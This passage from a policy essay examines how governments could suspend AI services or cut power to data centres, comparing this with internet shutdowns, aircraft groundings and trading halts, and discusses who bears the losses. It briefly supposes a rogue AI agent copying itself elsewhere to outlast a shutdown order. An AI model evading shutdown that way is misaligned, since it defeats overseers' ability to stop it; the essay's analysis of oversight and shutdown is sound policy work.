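*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), argues that US officials could not quickly and lawfully cut the power to a data centre to stop a rogue AI system. It lists six responses in order of escalation, with grid disconnection last because it is the least precise and most costly. The first five are monitoring, cancelling credentials, shutting down the model, having the operator shut down the site, and forcing network companies to disconnect the site.

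Cutting the power would matter mainly for a moderately dangerous system on hardware that officials can find but nobody will, or can, switch off. In the paper's example, a developer licenses a model to a mid-sized firm, which adapts it for cyber operations and runs it in a rented part of a shared data centre. The developer has no control over that copy. The AI Kill Switch Act might not help, because a firm of that size would probably earn less from the system than the bill's threshold of $500 million a year.

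Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) explains that the people who wrote the rules for the electricity grid never anticipated having to disconnect a customer urgently because of something happening inside its computers. Officials might eventually get a court order, but an agent could copy itself elsewhere while they waited.

*The President and the Power Grid*, an article in the Michigan Law Review, describes the federal government's emergency power over electricity as a power to order the temporary connection of power plants or transmission facilities during a war or an emergency. Using it to disconnect a customer would stretch it further than the Energy Department did when it ordered a delay to the closure of a Michigan coal plant. A federal appeals court rejected that order in September 2026 (Howland, 2026, *Court rejects DOE ‘emergency’ order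 delaying coal plant retirement as overstep*). The judges thought the department's reading of "emergency" would invite frequent interventions that the statute does not support. A rogue AI system would be a more convincing emergency than a plant closure, so the ruling does not settle whether the power could be used to cut off such a system's electricity.

A lawful order to cut grid power might also fail to shut a data centre down. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power. The US government relied on this ability during a heatwave in July 2026, when the Energy Department told data centres on the East Coast to run on their own generators (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*).

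Cutting power to a data centre could also harm other electricity customers. *Data centers can vanish from the grid in seconds* (Owens, 2026) describes an event in which Virginia's grid lost more than 3 gigawatts of data-centre demand, roughly the output of three large nuclear reactors, and treats it as a threat to reliability. Disconnecting one site would be a smaller shock, but it could in principle disturb the grid and still leave the AI system running. The power cut would then fail both the suitability and the balance steps of the proportionality test.

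These obstacles matter much less if the operator cooperates and unplugs the servers itself. Colgan and colleagues accept that officials might well ignore the legal obstacles in an emergency that threatened a whole society. The gap they identify is in less extreme emergencies where the operator does not cooperate. They argue that current proposals do little about this gap because they focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out the decision.

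### Jordan's exam restrictions

Among network shutdowns, Jordan's exam-day orders are about as narrow as any on record. The school-leaving exam, the Tawjihi, ran from 23 to 30 July 2026 at 590 centres. Jordan News' *Telecommunications Regulatory Commission* (2026) reports that the regulator had messaging apps blocked around those centres from a few minutes before each exam until shortly after it. The order was limited to particular services, places and times, as were the 2025 blocks, which lasted up to 90 minutes.

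Even these orders affect people who are not taking an exam. The regulator has acknowledged that areas beyond the schools may also lose access to the apps because of the way mobile coverage works, according to Jordan News' *Apps to be blocked during Tawjihi exams*. On 23 July, 133,122 students took the exam, an average of 226 per centre. If the towers around each centre served 2,000 other people, the block would have affected about nine bystanders for every candidate. Most would lose very little, but the owner of an online store near one centre complained in Jordan News' *Some Jordanians complain of app suspension during Tawjihi exams* that customers who could not use the apps took their business elsewhere.

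It is also unclear whether Jordan needs the blocks. In *Internet shutdowns during Jordan's national school exams*, a letter to the country's prime minister, Access Now notes that Jordan had repeatedly restricted apps or internet access for exams since 2018, but that nobody reported any such disruption in 2023. The exams evidently went ahead that year, though students may have cheated more.

Other governments have found it harder to keep exam shutdowns small. In June 2025 Syria promised to cut mobile service for the shortest time and in the smallest area possible, but the Internet Society (2025) found that national traffic fell considerably for 45 minutes. Iraq shortened its exam shutdowns from 90 minutes to 50 in August 2026, according to the Internet Society (2026), but they still covered the whole country.

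### Where accounts are more precise than cell towers

A telecom operator, like an AI company, can cut off a single customer's account. But the operator usually can't see what the customer is doing, because apps encrypt their traffic. An AI company runs the model on its own servers, so it can trace a harmful request to the account it came from.

In the hospital example, suspending the agent function affected 49,700 innocent accounts, or about 166 for every attacker. A filter that caught 99% of the attackers and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the function's other users would instead close 297 of the 300 attacking accounts and about 50 innocent ones, or one innocent account for every six attackers. The filter would have to keep running because the attackers could open new accounts. It would also have to examine everyone's requests, so a narrower order can require more surveillance.

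An order cannot be this precise when it depends on a trait that the company cannot check, such as nationality in the June 2026 order. Resold access also hides users from the developer. Suppose a tutoring company has 10,000 students and sends all their questions to a model through one account. If one student misuses it, the developer may have to choose between cutting off all 10,000 and doing nothing. The tutoring company could close that student's login, so officials should send the order there if they can find out that the company exists. Resellers could also attach an anonymous code to each customer's requests, which would let the developer block one person without learning who it was.

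Closing an account can also disable a product whose users have never heard of the model behind it. The model's developer may know that a pharmacy software company sends it a lot of text, but not that pharmacists use the answers to check for dangerous drug combinations. TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* advises companies to consider shutdowns when they negotiate with AI suppliers. A contract could identify uses that need a fallback before anyone turns the model off, but the official who issues the order may never see the contract.

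To switch off a model with open weights, officials would have to find each copy and deal with whoever runs it. Colgan and colleagues point out that running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the sites that could run one are smaller, more numerous and less visible. For such a model, having a telecom operator block a known address may be the most precise measure left.

### How far the comparison with shutdowns holds

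Governments shut down the internet for varied reasons. Many shutdowns target speech and assembly, whereas the proposed AI powers concern malfunction and misuse. However, Internet Society's *Shutdown Trends from 2019 to 2025* (2026) finds that exams have become the most prominent trigger. Exam shutdowns rose from 17 in 2019 to 85 in 2024, then fell to 59 in 2025, while protest shutdowns fell from 49 in 2019 to 23 in 2024. The share aimed at speech could be much larger than the protest figures suggest, because another 389 cases over the whole period are labelled only "government action", which means the researchers could not confidently identify a motive. The mix of motives also looks different when measured by cost. Eco-Business reports that shutdowns linked to information control cost Europe $11 billion in 2025.

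Internet shutdowns during exams are the better comparison for AI misuse, because in both cases a few people abuse a tool that many others use honestly, and the abusers may have alternatives. The Internet Society notes that students can also cheat with hidden earpieces and ordinary phone calls. Similarly, a hacker who loses access to one model can try another.

When an AI system malfunctions, the system itself is causing the damage. Suspending a faulty agent stops the source of that damage if no other copy is running, whereas cutting off a rioter's phone leaves the rioter in the street. A suspension for malfunction can therefore pass the suitability step more easily than most shutdowns. Freedom of expression would hardly be an issue for an agent that works inside one company and has no public users.

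The distinction is weaker for public chatbots, which people use to find information and to write. When Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok over sexualised images, they were responding to misuse, but they also restricted lawful expression. A government could also call an unwelcome answer about an election a malfunction. The court rulings on social media blocks remain relevant to these services, whatever reason a government gives for an order.

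### Groundings, recalls, trading halts and emergency stops

Several other kinds of emergency stop are better precedents than internet shutdowns for suspending an AI service that malfunctions. But they are a poor guide to how the power to suspend might be abused politically, because a minister rarely gains anything by grounding an aircraft.

In January 2024 a panel blew off a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight. The US aviation regulator grounded about 171 aircraft with the same type of panel and let them return after inspection. This supports defining an order by the suspected defect and stating at the start what will end it. Such an order would be harder to apply to AI, because nobody can yet inspect a model and certify that no other jailbreak will work. The aviation regulator also has engineers and long experience of judging such evidence. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting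 AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) proposes a comparable agency for AI, with its own emergency powers, because the government lacks a trusted process for testing claims about a model and choosing a proportionate remedy.

Product recalls offer a precedent for repairing a service while people keep using it. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about 2 million cars because they did too little to check that drivers were paying attention. It fixed the problem with a software update, so owners could keep their cars. An AI company can similarly add a filter to a hosted model. This suits a flaw the company already knows how to fix, but is less useful at the start of an attack, when the company may not yet have identified the flaw or found a remedy.

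Stock exchanges set the triggers and time limits for trading halts in advance. If the S&P 500 index of American shares falls 7% from the previous day's close before 3.25 pm, trading stops for 15 minutes. No official has to decide whether the fall is serious enough or remember to end the halt. AI lacks an equivalent public number, and an attacker who knew the trigger could set it off. Automatic halts therefore make more sense for a single agent session, where a false alarm delays one user by a few minutes, than for a model with millions of users.

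A well-designed emergency stop at a chemical plant moves the plant to a state that engineers chose beforehand, in which some equipment may keep running, such as the cooling pumps a reactor needs to stay safe. An emergency stop for an AI service could similarly end all agent sessions but let an older model answer questions for hospitals. Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School told Hall that companies have "no prayer" of making a kill switch work without the right policies in place.

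The owners of a chemical plant also have a strong reason to use an emergency stop, because an explosion would destroy their own property. An AI company may bear more of the cost of stopping its model than of the damage the model does to others. Michael Vermeer of RAND told Hall that companies' incentives do not favour using a kill switch, even where one is trivial to build. This is an argument for a legal power to order companies to use a kill switch, as well as a duty to have one.

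## Who bears the loss and who is compensated

When a government cuts off a network or an AI service, the people and firms that depended on it bear most of the loss. They can rarely recover that loss from their provider, an insurer or the government. Few courts have awarded money for shutdowns, and those that did awarded small sums to the people who sued.

### Licences, contracts and insurance

Indian mobile operators lose nearly $350,000 in revenue for every hour they have to cut the internet, according to a 2019 estimate by their trade association. The figure is crude, since a cut in one district must cost less than a cut across a whole state. *No Internet Means No Work, No Pay, No Food* (2023), a report by Human Rights Watch and the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital-rights group, found that operators have rarely resisted shutdown orders despite these losses. An operator that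 refuses risks a fine, criminal prosecution and the loss of its licence. The standard licence terms also let the government suspend a licence whenever it considers this "necessary or expedient" in the public interest. Pakistani law provides for compensating operators only after a proclaimed emergency.

A customer that loses service would normally seek compensation under its contract with the provider. But commercial contracts commonly include a force majeure clause, which excuses a party when an event outside its control prevents it from performing, and a government order is a standard example. The customer may get a refund for the days without service, but it seldom recovers lost profit.

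Suppose a tutoring company pays an AI developer $3,000 a month and charges families $60,000 a month. After a ten-day suspension, the developer might refund $1,000, while the company could owe families $20,000 for missed lessons. If its contract with the families has a force majeure clause that lets it keep the fees, the families bear that loss instead.

The US order of June 2026 would test such a clause, because it did not forbid Anthropic from serving Americans in the United States. An American customer could argue that the loss was really caused by Anthropic's lack of a nationality check, which was within the company's control. Anthropic could reply that nobody could have built one in the time the government allowed. Legion LegalTech sued the government instead.

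Insurance probably covers little of the loss. Ordinary business interruption policies usually require physical damage, such as a fire. Some cyber policies cover a supplier's outage, but insurers commonly exclude losses from government action. They have reason to avoid this risk, because a single order could bring claims from all of a provider's customers on the same day.

### Three judgments from West Africa

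The court of ECOWAS, the West African regional bloc, has ruled against several governments over shutdowns and has sometimes awarded money. Togo cut the internet on 5–10 and 19–21 September 2017, during protests for presidential term limits, according to CIVICUS Monitor, which tracks civic freedoms. Seven organisations and a journalist sued, and the government argued that online hate speech could have led to civil war.

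In *Amnesty International Togo and Others v. The Togolese Republic* (2020), the ECOWAS Court of Justice accepted that national security can justify restricting internet access, but only under a law that sets the conditions. Togo had not shown the court such a law, so the shutdown violated the applicants' freedom of expression. The court did not need to decide whether a narrower measure would have worked.

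The ECOWAS Court awarded 2 million CFA francs to each of the eight applicants who sued Togo over its internet shutdown, and nothing to people who had not sued. CIVICUS Monitor converts 2 million francs to $3,583, which makes the total about $28,700. The applicants had estimated the cost to Togo's economy at up to $1.8 million, so the award was about 1.6% of that upper figure.

Four organisations sued Guinea over internet cuts around its 2020 presidential election, and the government never filed a defence. In *Association des Blogueurs de Guinee and 3 others v. State of Guinea* (2023), the court found violations but refused compensation because the organisations had not named a sum. The Togolese applicants had also left the amount to be specified later, but the court awarded them compensation. In the Guinea judgment, the court added that anyone claiming a material loss must document it, for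 instance with receipts or proof of wages.

In May 2025 the same court ruled against Senegal, which had cut mobile internet in June and July 2023 after the conviction and arrest of an opposition leader. Ndiaga Gueye, an IT consultant, described lost work and missed deadlines. Senegal replied that such losses came from the unrest. Economists who estimate the cost of a shutdown also have difficulty separating its effects from those of the unrest around it. The judges held that the shutdown had violated Gueye's right to work. Olatayo, in *A Review of L’Association des Utilisateurs des Technologies de l’Information*, considers this finding one of the most significant parts of the ruling.

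Gueye and the association he leads each received 250,000 francs (about $450 at the exchange rate CIVICUS Monitor used for Togo) for the violation of their freedom of expression, and Gueye received another 250,000 for the violation of his right to work, according to *ECOWAS Court declares Senegal’s internet shutdown unlawful*. Olatayo explains that the court was compensating moral harm, such as distress and lost opportunities, and had not measured Gueye's financial losses. According to the review, sums this small are unlikely to deter a government, and informal workers often lack the documents a professional can produce.

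### Wages and food rations in India

Human Rights Watch and the Internet Freedom Foundation documented what such workers lose. Between July 2022 and February 2023, they interviewed more than 50 affected people in seven Indian states and territories, and over 20 lawyers, activists and other experts. They also requested records from all 28 state governments, and 15 provided some information. Interviews can show how a shutdown causes losses, but not how many people suffer them.

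Many of the interviewees worked in a public employment programme that guarantees rural households 100 days of paid work a year, at $2.47 to $4.02 a day. Supervisors record attendance by photographing workers twice a day in an app, which became compulsory at every site in January 2023. A supervisor in Rajasthan said that her team had worked 15 days in July 2022 but received pay for only 12, because the internet had failed on the other three. Each worker therefore lost roughly $7 to $12.

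Poor coverage at remote sites causes the same problem, and Human Rights Watch does not always distinguish it from shutdowns. When a shutdown is the cause, however, the government gets three days' work from the workers without paying them for it. The app also leaves no paper record, so workers would struggle to produce the proof of wages that the ECOWAS court wants.

Food rations depend on a connection too. Shops that distribute subsidised grain must check each customer's fingerprint against a national identity database, using a machine that connects through a mobile SIM card. A 45-year-old labourer in Ajmer district went to her shop on three days during a shutdown and could not get wheat. The shop gives out rations only on limited days each month, so she lost the entire month's ration and had to borrow grain. The formulas that multiply a daily loss by the length of a shutdown would leave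 out most of her loss.

The people who provide these services also lose income. Ration shopkeepers' earnings depend on how much grain they sell, and operators of village service centres, where people withdraw cash and file official forms, work on commission. A delivery rider in Meghalaya stayed home without pay for all four days of a shutdown in November 2022. Office workers in cities are better protected from mobile cuts because 94% of India's fixed-line connections are in urban areas.

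Business groups report much larger sums. The Udaipur Chamber of Commerce and Industry said that four days without mobile internet in mid-2022 cost businesses in the city $48 million. Top10VPN estimated that all shutdowns in India that year cost $184 million, so Udaipur's four days would account for 26% of the national total. At least one of the figures is probably far off, and the chamber had been campaigning against shutdowns.

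Some firms and professionals could pay to get around a shutdown. In November 2019, when fixed lines worked in Jammu but not in the Kashmir valley, thousands of Kashmiris took a train to Banihal, a town in Jammu about 60 miles from Srinagar, to file taxes and email invoices from internet cafes. Others could not get around it, and a food delivery company and an online shop for Kashmiri crafts reportedly closed after the internet went off that August.

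### Who gains

Shutdowns and blocks create demand for tools that get around them. When Uganda restored internet access in January 2026 but kept social media blocked, demand for VPNs rose to about 23 times its earlier daily average, according to Top10VPN figures reported in Eco-Business. Ugandans also downloaded Bitchat, a messaging app that works over Bluetooth, more than 28,000 times early that year. These figures don't measure how much the providers earned, since Bitchat and many VPNs are free.

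If a government suspends an AI model, rival developers gain some of the customers and revenue that the suspended company loses. They can also benefit from fear of another order. Dunham (2026) reports in *The case for keeping your AI options open* that Michael Pelosi, an executive at the AI company Cohere, cited the Anthropic suspension as a warning to companies that rely on one provider. The warning is sensible, but Cohere sells competing models. Developers would also have a commercial motive to report a rival's flaws to the government, so officials need to be able to check such reports themselves.

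### Who could switch to another model

An AI suspension would hurt customers very unequally, because some could change models in minutes and others could not.

| User | What they would lose | How easily they could switch |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who uses a chatbot occasionally | Very little | In minutes |
| A large company with several AI suppliers | Some quality and staff time | In days, or weeks if it must test the replacement first |
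| A small software firm whose product runs on one model | Its product, until the firm adapts it | Slowly, with few engineers and no second contract |
| That firm's customers | A service they may not know depends on AI | Only by waiting or finding another product |
| A blind person who uses a model to describe letters and screens | Some independence | Easily if another app works as well with their equipment |

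Switching costs weigh most heavily on small firms because much of the work is the same whatever a firm's size. If adapting and retesting a product takes 100 hours at $100 an hour, the $10,000 bill is 0.01% of annual revenue for a company that earns $100 million, but 5% for one that earns $200,000.

In June 2026 even small firms had an easy fallback, since Anthropic's older models stayed online. An order that closed a provider's whole interface would remove that option. All its customers would then turn to the same few rivals at once, which might not have enough computing power to serve them all. Large customers with reserved capacity would probably be served first.

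Trade publications have urged companies to prepare, including TechRadar in *AI vendor dependency is becoming a resilience risk* (August 2026). McEachran's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* (2026) advises organisations to plan for a shutdown. Such articles suggest that businesses are worried, but they are weak evidence of how many could switch suppliers, since a company may have a second supplier on paper and never have tested its product with that supplier's model.

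### Why officials rarely count the losses

Most officials who can suspend a service, like Russia's governors, have more to fear from an attack than from an unnecessary shutdown. The lost wages also do not come out of their departments' budgets, so officials have little reason to find out how large the losses are.

India's record fits this argument. A parliamentary committee had found no official research on whether shutdowns work. In February 2023 it again called for a study of their effectiveness and economic cost, and deplored the telecom department's "indifferent attitude". A few months earlier, India's foreign minister had dismissed complaints by asking whether an internet cut was worse than the loss of human lives. That comparison is valid only if shutdowns save lives, which the government had not shown.

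Governments seem to notice losses that affect them directly. The applicants in the Togo case alleged that operators had orders to keep government and diplomatic services connected while cutting off everyone else. When the US Commerce Department partly restored Mythos 5, the list of permitted users included government agencies. Exemptions like these can be justified, but they mean the officials behind an order feel less of its effects.

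A loss to the government will restrain officials only if it falls on the office that makes the decision. Indian shutdowns continue even though they disrupt the government's own employment and food programmes. The officials who order them mostly work for state home departments, while a central ministry runs the employment programme.

Political pressure could partly offset this incentive problem. A popular AI model has millions of users and a developer with lobbyists and investors, so a minister who suspended it would hear complaints within hours. Day labourers in Rajasthan have much less influence during an internet shutdown. The problem is therefore probably worse for a specialised tool with few users, or for an order that, like Russia's list of approved sites, exempts those most able to complain.

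### Compensation, cost statements and expiry dates

The AI Kill Switch Act would not entitle anyone to compensation. A scheme that demanded receipts, as the ECOWAS court does for material losses, would mainly help firms with accountants. A flat daily payment to every business account would be simpler. Suppose a suspended model has 1 million such accounts, and the government owes each of them $20 a day from the fourth day:

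> whole model, ten days: 1,000,000 × $20 × 7 = $140 million
>
> one function that 5% of accounts use: 50,000 × $20 × 7 = $7 million

Officials would have a strong reason to narrow the order, and three days to work out how before they owed compensation. Because the payment would be partial, customers would also still have a reason to keep a fallback.

The main objection is that fear of the bill could make officials hesitate in a real emergency. The three free days largely remove this worry at the start of an attack, but if the danger lasts a month, a department might restore a dangerous model to save money. Paying compensation from general taxation would remove that pressure, but also most of the incentive to be careful. As a compromise, the department could pay only for days on which a court later found the order wider or longer than necessary, and general taxation could cover the rest.

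Money is a poor remedy for some losses, such as a blind person's loss of access to their post, so restoring service quickly may be worth more. Indian courts have occasionally ended shutdowns early. In December 2019 the high court in Assam ordered the state to restore mobile internet, which came back after nine days. In March 2022 the Calcutta High Court halted a planned eight-day series of exam shutdowns on its third day. Neither ruling delayed the start of the shutdowns, because the judges acted after the orders had taken effect.

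A second proposal would require officials to state the losses they expect from an order. A full economic estimate would take too long in an emergency and might be unreliable, since published estimates of the cost of one day without internet in India differ by a factor of 21. Officials could list how many accounts the order affects, which essential services depend on the model, and what fallback those services have. Developers hold much of this information and could file it in advance. If the danger were immediate, officials could issue the statement within 72 hours after the order.

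The greater risk is that the cost statement becomes a formality. Indian officials already have to give reasons for each shutdown, and Human Rights Watch describes the committees that review their orders as a rubber stamp. The statement would restrain officials more if a court could cancel an order that lacked one.

Automatic expiry is the easiest proposal to defend against the objection that it causes delay, because it doesn't slow the first order. The risk is that an order lapses while the threat continues, or that an attacker waits for the end date. Officials can prevent this by renewing the order, but India's experience suggests that easy renewals make a time limit almost meaningless. Each renewal could therefore require new evidence and approval from someone outside the department. A three-day order extended a week at a time would need four renewals to last a month, a small burden for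 officials who still had evidence of the danger.
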